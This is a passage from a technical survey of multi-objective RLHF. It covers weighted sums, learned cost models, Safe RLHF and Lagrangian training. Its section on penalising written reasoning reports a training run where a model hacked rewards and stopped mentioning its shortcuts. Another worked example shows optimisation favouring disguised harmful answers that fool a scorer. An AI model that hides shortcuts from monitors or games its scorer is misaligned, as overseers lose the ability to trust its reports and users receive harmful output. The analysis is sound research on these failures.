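The theorem assumes that any distribution over responses is available, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some of them. Averaging two of these distributions usually gives one that the network cannot produce exactly, so its value set need not be convex.

A model with one parameter θ shows the problem. Let the probabilities of the full answer, the partial answer and the refusal be proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ). Raising θ always increases average helpfulness and reduces average harmlessness, so every value of θ gives a point on the model's Pareto front. But the model cannot mix refusals and full answers without also giving partial answers. At θ = 0, the balanced model averages (4.67, 4.67), which is below the line between the two extremes. Every weighted sum is highest at one of the extremes, so without a KL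 penalty no weights make the balanced model optimal. With a uniform reference, equal weights of 1 and β = 1, the balanced model becomes optimal. At β = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to do this, and the optimum is close to an extreme.

A duality gap measures this loss. Suppose a developer wants the highest helpfulness with an average harmlessness of at least 4.67. The one-parameter model can reach a helpfulness of at most 4.67, at θ = 0. Solving the dual problem, which means finding the best multiplier on the constraint, gives 5.33. A policy free to mix refusals and full answers could achieve 5.33, so the gap of 0.67 is the helpfulness lost because the model cannot mix them.

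*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds this gap for language models. The constrained problem is convex over distributions but not over the parameters of a transformer. The paper uses ν to measure the network's error in approximating the distributions it would need, and proves that the duality gap is at most a multiple of ν. The errors in the reward and constraints are at most of order √ν, so making ν a hundred times smaller reduces these bounds only tenfold. This guarantee is weaker but still useful for a very flexible model, though ν is hard to measure. In experiments with Alpaca-7B, models trained with multipliers computed as if every distribution were available fell short of small safety targets and overshot large ones.

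### How much capacity is enough

Theory for simpler networks suggests when limited capacity matters. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks that predict several quantities from the same inputs through one shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are quantities to predict, the network can predict all of them as well as possible at once. The front is then a single point, which can be reached with any positive weights.

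With fewer units, the tasks compete, and the achievable results form several curved surfaces. Some balanced solutions lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, and no choice of weights reaches them. For a layer with one unit, Hu and colleagues show that weights can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions leaves no pair negatively correlated. Otherwise, under mild assumptions, weights miss part of the front. For randomly drawn tasks, the chance of meeting this condition falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

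Two tasks always meet the condition, because flipping the sign of one is enough. Failures of this type therefore need at least three tasks, and much RLHF work has only two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is only mildly reassuring, because the one-parameter model shows that other restrictions can cause failures with two objectives.

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit to predict the torques of three robot arms. They tried 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered around those that suited one or two arms, leaving much of the middle of the front empty. Two methods that adjust the balance between tasks during training found solutions there. This is convincing evidence that the gap exists for a network of that size. But a single hidden unit for three tasks is an extreme case, and the theory does not cover nonlinear networks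 such as language models.

They also propose a simple repair, training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. The average results then lie on the line between those of the two networks, so the value set is convex again and every point on its front is optimal for some choice of weights. A developer could do the same with two language models, one cautious and one more forthcoming. The average results would match the theory, but two people asking the same question could be treated very differently.

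### Trade-offs lost in training

A set of weights may also fail to produce the intended trade-off because training stops short of the optimum. In Ambadkar and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, such as robot locomotion, the gradients for different objectives opposed each other in 36–53% of training steps. Summing the objectives' advantages before each update cancelled 60–65% of their combined size.

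The D3PO method limits the size of the update for each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also penalises the policy for behaving similarly under different weights. It produced wider and better fronts than earlier methods while keeping linear weights, so at least some of the trade-offs those methods missed were reachable with linear weights. However, limiting the updates separately is a nonlinear step, so D3PO does not exactly follow the gradient of the weighted sum.

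Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, also object to weighted sums because of conflicting gradients. Their method trains directly on preference pairs for each objective. It starts from the weighted gradient and shifts it to help the objective that would otherwise improve least. A cap based on the developer's weights stops this shift from favouring a low-priority objective too much. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than existing methods in summarisation and safety training with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

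This is a different problem from a concave front. Chen and colleagues prove that any point their method converges to is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. The improvement must therefore come from reaching a better critical point or approaching one sooner. Conflicting gradients are also unavoidable at the end of successful training, since on the Pareto front no small change improves every objective.

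### Reaching a trade-off and putting ethics first

Even if a weighted sum can reach every trade-off, a large ethical weight may not produce the ethical-optimal one. In the disc example from the discussion of thresholds, positive weights reach every point on the front except its two ends, one of which is the ethical-optimal point.

An ethical weight can exist even when a weighted sum can't reach every trade-off. If the model with three responses has to be deterministic, its value set is three separate points, and no weights reach (4, 4). But with a weight of 1 on helpfulness, any harmlessness weight above 1 selects the refusal, which is the ethical-optimal response. Concave parts of the front therefore don't invalidate the ethical-weight theorem, though they matter to a developer who wants a compromise.

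Bao and colleagues also object that, in a weighted sum, a high score on one value can offset a serious violation of another. They therefore recommend hard constraints, or a lexicographic order, where some values must come first. This is a strong objection to any weight that a developer picks without knowing the threshold, but it does not show that every weight fails.

Their evidence doesn't settle this. They cite a finding that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot generated had exploitable vulnerabilities, and attribute it to the structure of scalar rewards. But insecure code could have many causes, including insecure examples in the training data. In their own pilot, they tested four models on 91 difficult prompts and judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the conflict or uncertainty properly. They didn't compare models trained on a weighted sum with models trained another way.

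### The case for a nonlinear score

Vamplew and colleagues argue that nonlinear utility functions often describe what people want more accurately than weighted sums do. They give two examples from work on fairness, where each objective represents the interests of one person or group. The generalised Gini function sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Nash social welfare multiplies the values and takes the root, which for two objectives is the square root of their product. In the example with three responses, using Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the scores are as follows:

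| Policy | Average values | Mean | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Always give a partial answer | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always answer in full | (10, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between refusing and answering in full | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean gives the coin the same score as either extreme, whereas both nonlinear functions score it higher. Multiplying all the harmlessness scores by 100 would leave the Nash welfare ranking unchanged but greatly change the effect of a fixed weight. However, Nash welfare needs non-negative values with a meaningful zero, which scores learned from comparisons lack.

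A defender of weighted sums can reply that the nonlinear functions selected no policy that a weighted sum could not also make optimal. If policies can randomise and only the average score on each objective matters, a best policy under any increasing utility function can be chosen from the Pareto front, and some set of weights makes that policy optimal too. For example, the coin-flip policy is among the optimal policies at equal weights.

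A nonlinear function has an advantage when circumstances change, because a weight that suits one environment may not suit another. Suppose the full answer becomes twice as helpful, with values of (20, 0). Equal weights now favour answering in full every time, but Nash welfare is still highest with the fair coin, which averages (10, 5). A weighted sum can support that choice only if the developer notices the change and doubles the harmlessness weight.

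The reply also depends on judging a policy by its averages. The fair coin gives a completely harmful answer half the time. If the developer applies the utility function to each response and then averages, the coin scores 3 under Gini and 0 under Nash, and the partial answer becomes the best choice. RLHF can handle this for single responses, because min(H, S) or any other function of the two scores is just another reward. Wang and colleagues' theorem still holds, so a weighted sum can match or beat the resulting averages, but it cannot make the partial answer the most likely response. The conditional rewards that made harmlessness a precondition for helpfulness are also nonlinear scores of this kind.

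Longer interactions are harder because, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, the utility function has to apply to the accumulated values and not to the reward at each step. Suppose the first turn of a conversation earns (1, 0) and the second earns (0, 1). Taking the minimum at each turn gives a total of 0, but the minimum of the accumulated values is 1. The best next response therefore depends on what the model has already achieved on each objective, which standard single-reward algorithms don't track. Having many objectives is another obstacle because most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only with a few, and most published work uses two to four.

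## Learned reward models in place of known rewards

So far we have assumed that the scores H and S are correct. In the Public Civility Game they are correct by definition, because the designer sets the rewards, such as −10 for hitting somebody. A language model's harmlessness score, however, is an estimate that a neural network has learned from human judgements. The ethical-weight theorem applies whether or not this estimate is accurate, so a large enough weight gives every optimal policy the highest achievable harmlessness score. Whether people would also judge those policies safe depends on what the network has learned.

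### What comparisons can measure

Scores learned from comparisons include an arbitrary additive constant for each prompt. With a fixed weight, this constant is harmless because it cancels from the threshold formula and from the odds under a KL penalty. But it matters for any rule that depends on where zero falls on the score scale, such as a limit on average cost or a reward that depends on whether a response counts as safe.

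Dai and colleagues fix the zero with safety labels. The loss for their cost model C is

L = −E[log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂))] − E[log σ(s₁C(y₁)) + log σ(s₂C(y₂))],

where y₁ is the more harmful response of the pair, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The labels in the second term act like comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is 0.

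The scale of the scores depends on how consistently people choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people pick one response over the other. If 60% of annotators call response A more harmful than B, the gap is 0.41, compared with 2.20 if 90% do and 4.60 if 99% do. Suppose that 99% of careful annotators would agree on a pair, but a fifth of all answers come from people clicking at random. The share choosing A falls to 89.2% and the gap to 2.11. This smaller gap more than doubles the ethical weight required for that pair, although the responses have not changed.

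The scores also measure agreement rather than severity. Annotators may agree 99% of the time that an insult is worse than a polite reply, and 99% of the time that instructions for a poison are worse than a refusal. The score gap is 4.60 in both cases, so a weighted sum penalizes the insult as much as the poison instructions. The designer of an ethical MDP can give the worse act a larger penalty, but these comparisons don't show how much worse one act is than the other. When annotators are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops.

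A weight therefore has meaning only in relation to the reward models it multiplies. Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models in each of three rounds, so even with the same annotators and instructions, a harmlessness weight of 5 in the first round need not have had the same effect as a weight of 5 in the third.

### When two safe answers no longer tie

Learned costs, unlike the rewards in the civility game, almost never tie exactly, so a large weight on them can determine which of two safe answers scores higher.

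Suppose that a user asks a sensitive but legitimate question, and that the model can give three responses:

| Response | Cost | Helpfulness | Total at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 3.0w |
| Safe, useful answer | −2.9 | 3 | 3 + 2.9w |
| Harmful answer | 3.0 | 6 | 6 − 3.0w |

The refusal and the useful answer are both well on the safe side of zero, but the refusal has the highest total when the weight w is above 25, because 0.1w then exceeds 2.5.

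A cost gap of 0.1 means that about 52.5% of annotators would call the useful answer more harmful. Distinguishing that preference from a coin toss with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,500 judgements of this pair. The helpfulness gap of 2.5 means that 92% of annotators would find the useful answer more helpful. When the weight on cost is above 25, the cost gap outweighs the helpfulness gap, so the useful answer loses even though annotators are almost evenly split on which answer is more harmful.

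The useful answer is best at every weight between 0.51 and 25. Most developers would want a weight in that range, but the theorem's threshold is 25, so none of these weights is an ethical weight for the learned cost. With learned scores, a developer therefore has reason to stay below the weight the theorem requires. The same weight must also serve all prompts, and nothing guarantees that any weight is both high enough to rule out every harmful answer and low enough that small differences in learned cost don't decide between safe answers.

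A large weight on cost causes problems even on ordinary prompts. No sensible answer to a question about boiling an egg is harmful, so the differences in cost between answers are mostly noise or a matter of style, but the weight still multiplies them. If noise typically separates two answers by 0.2, a weight of 25 makes that gap count as much as 5 points of helpfulness.

If every negative cost is clipped to 0, the refusal and the useful answer tie on harmlessness, and the useful answer wins at any weight above 1. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, clip the cost this way when they choose among several sampled responses. But the gap between safe and unsafe responses can still be small. If an unsafe response has a cost of 0.05 and is 3 points more helpful than the best safe one, the weight must exceed 60 for the safe one to win. Replacing the cost with a label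 of 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe widens the gap to 1, so the weight only has to exceed 3. With either change, the outcome depends on whether the cost model classifies a response as safe or unsafe.

### How accurate the scores are

In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested their models on comparisons and labels held back from training. The last column gives results for a pair of models trained on balanced data from all three rounds.

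| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful of two responses | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| More harmful of two responses | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

About one pair of responses in four or five was ranked in the wrong order, and after the first round about one response in seven was misclassified as safe or unsafe. The drop in the last row coincides with the start of red-teaming, in which researchers looked for prompts that still drew unsafe responses.

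Much of the error in ranking comes from disagreement between annotators. Two annotators agreed on helpfulness 69.0% of the time and on safety 66.5% of the time. If annotators choose independently, and the majority view has the same probability p in every pair, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This puts p at about 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety. No scorer could match one annotator's choices more often than that, and the limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. By this rough calculation, the cost models were already within about five points of the best possible ranking accuracy, so a better network would not have helped much without better judgements.

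Asking about the two qualities separately improved the judgements. When annotators gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed only 61.7% of the time. The researchers inspected a tenth of the annotations, and the share they approved fell from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with a single preference.

### Whether comparisons push safe answers over the line

Pandit and colleagues argue that the more basic problem is training a cost model on comparisons at all. Even when two responses are both harmless, the comparison term requires one of them to have the higher cost. With K responses to a prompt, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and cause the model to score a safe response as unsafe.

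Their example has five responses and therefore ten pairs. One safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9. A second safe response has cost c, and annotators always judge it slightly more harmful than the first. Counting ten comparisons and five labels, the part of the loss that depends on c is

−10 log σ(c + 0.9) − 5 log σ(−c).

The minimum is at c ≈ 0.12. The cost model would call the second response unsafe although every label says that it is safe.

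The example, however, doesn't match Dai and colleagues' loss, in which each comparison includes the labels of both its responses, so ten comparisons involving a response include ten copies of its label. Replacing the 5 with a 10 moves the minimum to c = −0.45, halfway between the other response and zero, and the response stays safe. More generally, at c = 0 each label term pulls the cost down with a strength of ½, while each comparison with a response of negative cost pushes it up with a strength of less than ½. Comparisons among responses with negative costs therefore can't push a safe response's cost above zero. The example also counts the same pair ten times, though each pair occurs only once among five responses.

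Pandit and colleagues give another example, in which the loss is 12.2 for a pair that the cost model scored correctly. But they put the safe response first, whereas Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one first. In the right order, the loss is about 0.44.

Part of the critique still holds after these corrections. In the corrected example, the two safe responses still end up 0.45 apart, which at a weight of 10 is equivalent to 4.5 points of helpfulness. Comparisons among safe responses create these differences, and a large weight magnifies them.

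Pandit and colleagues also found errors that can be explained without any argument about the loss. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response is that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model gives this response a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It gives 0.70 to a refusal to help with obtaining data from government databases, apparently because the refusal uses words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" to explain what is wrong with the request. With a weight of 10, that refusal loses 7 points.

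Their replacement is a classifier, LLaMA-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on 2,500 prompts and responses, each labelled safe or unsafe without reference to any other response. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. They compared the two cost models on responses that two language models each gave to 1,000 prompts. One language model was trained with Safe RLHF and the other with their own method, CS-RLHF. Human experts judged the same responses.

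| Responses from | Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 |

When either cost model classified a response as safe, the experts agreed 91–94% of the time. The models differ in how many responses they classify as safe. At least 714 of the first thousand responses were safe, and the older model identified 86 of them, or 12% at most. A policy trained hard against the older model's score would lose many good answers.

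The newer model has the opposite weakness and misses more of the unsafe responses. The 92% agreement with human judgement that Pandit and colleagues report appears to be the average of its two shares, 90.8% and 93.8%, which leave out the responses it marked unsafe. At most 286 of the first thousand responses were unsafe, and the newer model passed 72 unsafe ones, so it missed at least a quarter of them. In the second thousand it missed at least 35%. The older model missed at most 11% in the first thousand and 23% in the second.

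The same team tested both cost models on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. The score counts suitable answers to harmless prompts and suitable refusals of harmful ones. Human judges gave the Safe RLHF model's responses a score of 0.89, while the newer cost model gave them 0.91 and the older one 0.07. Because these are totals, the newer model and the judges may have disagreed about individual responses despite their similar scores. But the gap between the judges' score and the older model's is far too large to be due to chance.

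The 86% accuracy in one paper and the near-total failure to recognise safe responses in the other can both be correct, because the tests differed. Dai and colleagues tested their cost model on data similar to its training data. Pandit and colleagues used prompts with many jailbreaks and sensitive words, and a stricter rule that counts any content that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user intends. They had trained their own classifier on data of that kind. A scorer's accuracy depends on the responses it scores, and reinforcement learning changes those responses by optimising for high scores.

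### How a high weight magnifies an error

Suppose that the learned harmlessness of one response is too high by ε and that all other scores are correct. In the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the error adds wε to the combined score, so it multiplies the odds of that response against any other by

exp(wε / β).

For an error of 0.1, the factors are:

| w | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
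| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 148 |
| 25 | 12 | 72 billion |

The last row uses the weight at which the refusal overtook the useful answer, and an error of 0.1 equals the cost gap between the two responses.

A higher weight on harmlessness can make a model safer even when it magnifies the scorer's errors. If the errors are independent of true harmlessness and both are normally distributed under the reference model, a higher weight raises the average of each in proportion to its variance. The model then becomes safer, though by less than the increase in its scores. The danger comes from harmful responses that the scorer rates as very safe.

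Take three equally helpful kinds of response to a harmful request. A refusal has a harmlessness of 3, and the scorer gets it right. An openly harmful answer has −5, also correctly scored. A harmful answer in disguise, written perhaps as a scene in a novel, has a true harmlessness of −5 but a learned score of 3.5. The reference model gives the disguised answer 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. With β = 1, the optimal policy is as follows:

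| w | Refusal | Openly harmful | Disguised and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 96.7% | 0.03% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 80.2% | about 0 | 19.8% |
| 10 | 25.0% | about 0 | 75.0% |
| 20 | 0.2% | about 0 | 99.8% |

The policy is safest at a weight of about 0.8, where 3.1% of its responses are harmful. At a weight of 20, nearly all of its responses are harmful. The average learned score rises steadily with the weight, from about −0.96 to 3.5, so a developer who tracked only that score would think the policy was improving.

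With a learned score Ŝ, the expected harmlessness of the optimal policy changes with the weight at the rate Cov(S, Ŝ)/β instead of Var(S)/β, where the covariance is taken over responses from the current policy. The covariance is positive as long as Ŝ still separates good responses from bad ones among those the model gives. Early in training, openly harmful answers keep it positive. Once those are gone, the remaining differences in Ŝ are mostly errors, and the covariance can turn negative. The guarantee that a higher weight always makes the optimum safer on average still holds with a KL penalty, but not when the learned score has errors of this kind.

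*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar result by lowering β instead of raising w. In its model, the learned reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true quality of a response and s is a spurious feature that happens to be rewarded in the preference data. The spurious feature multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by exp((1 − α)s/β), and this factor can dominate as β shrinks. Gans constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in training. The error factor depends on w and β only through their ratio w/β, so raising the harmlessness weight tenfold exposes the model to errors in that score as much as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth.

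High accuracy on a test set offers limited protection, because the test covers responses that the reference model tends to write. Suppose the root-mean-square error on such responses is e. If training concentrates the policy on one response with reference probability p, the error on that response can be as large as e/√p and still be consistent with the test result. With e = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the error can reach 10 points.

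Pandit and colleagues analyse the same problem for a model that samples several candidates and picks one by its combined score. If the helpfulness and cost scores each have a root-mean-square error of at most e, the combined score has an error of at most (1 + w)e, where w is the weight. Their final bound on the loss from choosing badly omits the factor 1 + w, although the previous step requires it. With the factor restored, the bound grows linearly with w.

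### A penalty on written reasoning

A perfectly accurate score can still do damage if it measures the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a task's reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

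The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The model's wording changed far more than its behavior. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

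The exponential formula suggests that a small penalty could raise the silent share of shortcuts from 11.2% to 36.4%. Suppose the model chooses between an honest solution, an openly discussed shortcut and a silent one, with a penalty of w for discussing a shortcut. The penalty multiplies the odds of an open shortcut against a silent one by exp(−w/β) and does not change the odds of a silent shortcut against an honest solution. For the silent share to rise that much, the odds of an open shortcut against a silent one must fall by a factor of about 4.5, which corresponds to a penalty of only 1.5β. A much larger penalty would eliminate open shortcuts, and all remaining shortcuts would be silent.

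This simple account predicts that shortcuts as a whole become rarer, since some of the probability taken from open shortcuts goes to honest solutions. In Google's run, however, shortcuts apparently became more common. The most likely reason is that the task reward kept favouring them.

The case also doesn't test weights, because Google compared a run in which the penalty affected the reasoning with one in which it did not, and published no runs with stronger or weaker penalties. The task did not involve harmlessness in the sense of the earlier sections either. The case is best read as a measured example of a penalty whose effect differed from its target. The equivalent for a harmlessness score that responds to alarming words would be a model that learns to leave out those words, and a higher weight on that score would only make the model learn this faster.

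### Limiting the damage

The factor exp(wε/β) makes learned scores sound hopeless, but it describes odds rather than harm. Suppose that no learned harmlessness score is wrong by more than ε. A response that overtakes the truly safest one in the learned ranking can then be at most 2ε less safe in reality. Combining this with the earlier bound for imperfect training gives a true ethical shortfall of at most

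2ε + (G + η)/w,

where G is the most that any policy can gain in helpfulness over the response with the best learned score. The part due to errors doesn't grow with the weight. A scorer that is nearly right about *every* response is therefore safe to use with a large weight, at least as far as harm is concerned. It may still give up a lot of helpfulness for differences smaller than its own errors.

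This defence is weak because the theorem holds with a learned score only if the error is small in every case, while accuracy on a test set measures the average error. In the example with the disguised answer, the largest error is 8.5, so the bound allows a shortfall of 17 and guarantees nothing.

Absolute labels, which Pandit and colleagues recommend, reduce the other problem, the magnified differences between safe responses. A classifier's scores pass through the function σ, which maps those of very safe responses close to 0 and those of very unsafe ones close to 1. If the costs of −3.0, −2.9 and 3.0 in the earlier example were the scores before this step, the outputs would be 0.047, 0.052 and 0.953. The useful answer would be best at every weight from 3.3 to about 530, instead of from 0.51 to 25. The ratio of the highest acceptable weight to the lowest would be about three times as large.

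An output of this kind also gives the weight w a definite meaning. Pandit and colleagues use binary cross-entropy loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so an output equal to the true probability minimises the expected loss. If the classifier is well calibrated, so that 5% of the responses with an output of 0.05 are unsafe, w is the number of helpfulness points a developer would give up to prevent one certainly unsafe response. That number can carry over to another calibrated classifier if the labelling rule and the helpfulness scale stay the same.

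A scorer can easily lose calibration when developers give one type of example more weight in the loss, a common practice that Gans considers. If unsafe examples count nine times as much as safe ones, the output that minimizes the loss for a response with a 10% chance of being unsafe is 50%. A developer who then also puts a high weight on that output has counted the priority on safety twice. Gans advises training the scorer without such a preference and applying it afterwards, where people can see it and change it.

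The experimental evidence on absolute labels is mixed. People preferred CS-RLHF's responses to Safe RLHF's in 59.5% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. But CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the form of the penalty, so the labels may not explain the improvement. Dai and colleagues had tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost and found it much less effective at improving harmlessness than their mixture of labels and comparisons. One plausible explanation is that a label doesn't show which of two unsafe responses is worse, and a model that initially writes many unsafe responses needs that information to improve.

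Setting a target instead of a weight removes the dependence on scale. With MAP, described in the discussion of trade-offs, a developer can ask for an average score at some percentile of the original model's scores. Doubling every harmlessness score doubles the target and halves the multiplier, so the policy stays the same. A target also limits the effect of errors in the learned score. If the score overstates the harmlessness of the final model's responses by ε on average, the true average is at most ε below the target, however large the multiplier. People can estimate ε by judging a sample of those responses, without checking every response the model could give.

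When training exploits a particular flaw in a reward, correcting the flaw may help more than adjusting the weights, as it did in the translation experiments of Ichihara and colleagues. Here, that would mean collecting disguised harmful answers as they appear and adding them to the cost model's training data. Dai and colleagues did something similar by searching for new failures before the second and third rounds.

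Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and use the scores to choose among its responses. Gans proves that a model trained to concentrate on the best responses for one set of weights does worse under some other weights than a system that keeps a broad range of responses and chooses among them once the weights are known. The comparison is idealised because it assumes that the system can find the best response and score it correctly. But choosing from a limited sample also limits how far wrong scores can shift the output. If the model writes n responses and the scorer picks one, no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the model alone, whatever the weights and however large the error.

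In the example with the disguised answer, a scorer choosing the best of ten responses would pick the disguised one whenever it appeared, which is 9.6% of the time. Training with a weight of 20 would raise its share to 99.8%. Pandit and colleagues report that choosing among ten candidates gave safe responses more than 90% of the time with their scores, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Choosing among ten requires generating ten times as much text for each answer, and it also limits how much the scorer can improve responses when it is right.

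## Lagrangian training: adjusting the weight to meet a safety limit

A fixed weight must suit the scales of two learned scores, the strength of the KL penalty and every prompt. Lagrangian training adjusts the weight until the model meets a limit on average harm, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. MAP also works from targets, but it computes its multipliers before training, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier during training.

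### The Safe RLHF algorithm

Dai and colleagues start from the separate helpfulness and cost models described earlier, here written H and C. Ideally, no response to any prompt would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning has difficulty enforcing a condition on every response, so they limit the average instead:

maximise E[H(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b.

The limit b was 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two. A negative limit leaves a margin, because costs vary between responses and an average of 0 would allow many of them to be positive.

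The Lagrangian form of the problem is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[H] − λ(E[C] − b).

If a policy's average cost is above b, raising λ lowers this expression without bound, so that policy can't be the solution. If the average cost is below b, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only helpfulness remains. The solution is therefore the most helpful policy within the limit.

Training approaches this solution by repeating three steps:

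1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the two scorers rate them.
2. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the model to increase (H − λC) / (1 + λ), minus a KL penalty.
3. The multiplier changes by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(C̄ − b), where C̄ is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size.

The first round started with λ = 1 and α = 0.01. At those values, an average cost 3 points above or below the limit would raise or lower the multiplier by about 3% in one update. Updating ln λ keeps λ positive. A small multiplier changes slowly because the change in ln λ is proportional to λ. At λ = 0.1, the same excess of 3 points raises the multiplier by only 0.3%.

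Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier, but it also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to helpfulness as λ rises. Dai and colleagues apply half of the penalty to helpfulness and half to cost, so after the division its coefficient stays at β/2, or 0.05 in their runs, while the weight on helpfulness shrinks. Weights that sum to one limit how safe a model can become, as explained earlier, but the limit hardly matters here because at a coefficient of 0.05 a cost gap of one point still changes the odds by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million.

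### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

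These figures cover the whole pipeline, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement. Each round also used newly trained scorers, and the second and third rounds added prompts from red-teaming.

A second experiment better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on H − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 came at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 came at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

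The results at high weights are consistent with the ethical-weight theorem. An ethical weight is supposed to put harmlessness first no matter how much helpfulness is lost, and a weight of 100 apparently came close to doing so. The sweep shows that developers may not want that outcome.

The shortfall at weights 1 and 2 is harder to interpret because, in theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same policy if the KL penalty is the same. Safe RLHF may have done better because it changed the weight during training, or because the best fixed weight was not among the seven tested.

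### How precise a multiplier has to be

A small example suggests how easily a sweep can miss the right value. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses it to study training dynamics. A model can answer a single prompt in two ways. The first response has a helpfulness of 1 and the second 0, but the safety limit allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives the first response 30% of the time, and β is 0.05.

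The exponential formula for the optimal policy gives a correct multiplier of 1, where the two responses have equal combined scores and the model stays at the reference. The first response's share rises to 76% with a fixed weight of 0.9 and falls to about 5% with a weight of 1.1. An error of 10% in either direction therefore misses the target badly, and neighbouring weights in the sweep by Dai and colleagues differed by at least a factor of two.

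An ethical weight does not need to be as precise as the multiplier, since any value above the threshold works. Suppose the designer of the Public Civility Game requires an average ethical value of at least 1.2, half of the maximum. Without a KL penalty, the best policy within this limit alternates equally between the regimented and ethical behaviours, and the multiplier is 0.7. A fixed weight even slightly above 0.7 selects the ethical behaviour every time, which raises the ethical value to 2.4, twice the required minimum, and lowers the individual value from 1.43 to 0.59.

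If the designer instead sets the limit at 2.4, the highest ethical value any policy can reach, every multiplier of 0.7 or more solves the problem, because a larger multiplier cannot raise the ethical value further. Ethical weights are thus the multipliers for the strictest limit that any policy can meet. For any looser limit that still affects the choice of policy, a weight that is too large raises ethical value beyond the limit and reduces helpfulness.

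Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, found this pattern in language models. They left the model unchanged and chose, from several sampled responses, the one with the highest score H − λC. With Llama-3.2-3B, the calculated multiplier was 0.6. With smaller values, responses exceeded the cost limit. With larger values, they met it but lost more helpfulness than necessary. At 2.0, the additional gain in harmlessness was marginal.

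As the discussion of the KL penalty showed, the expected cost of the optimal policy never rises as λ increases. A developer can therefore find the multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval of λ values, as long as the safety limit lies between the expected costs at the interval's two ends.

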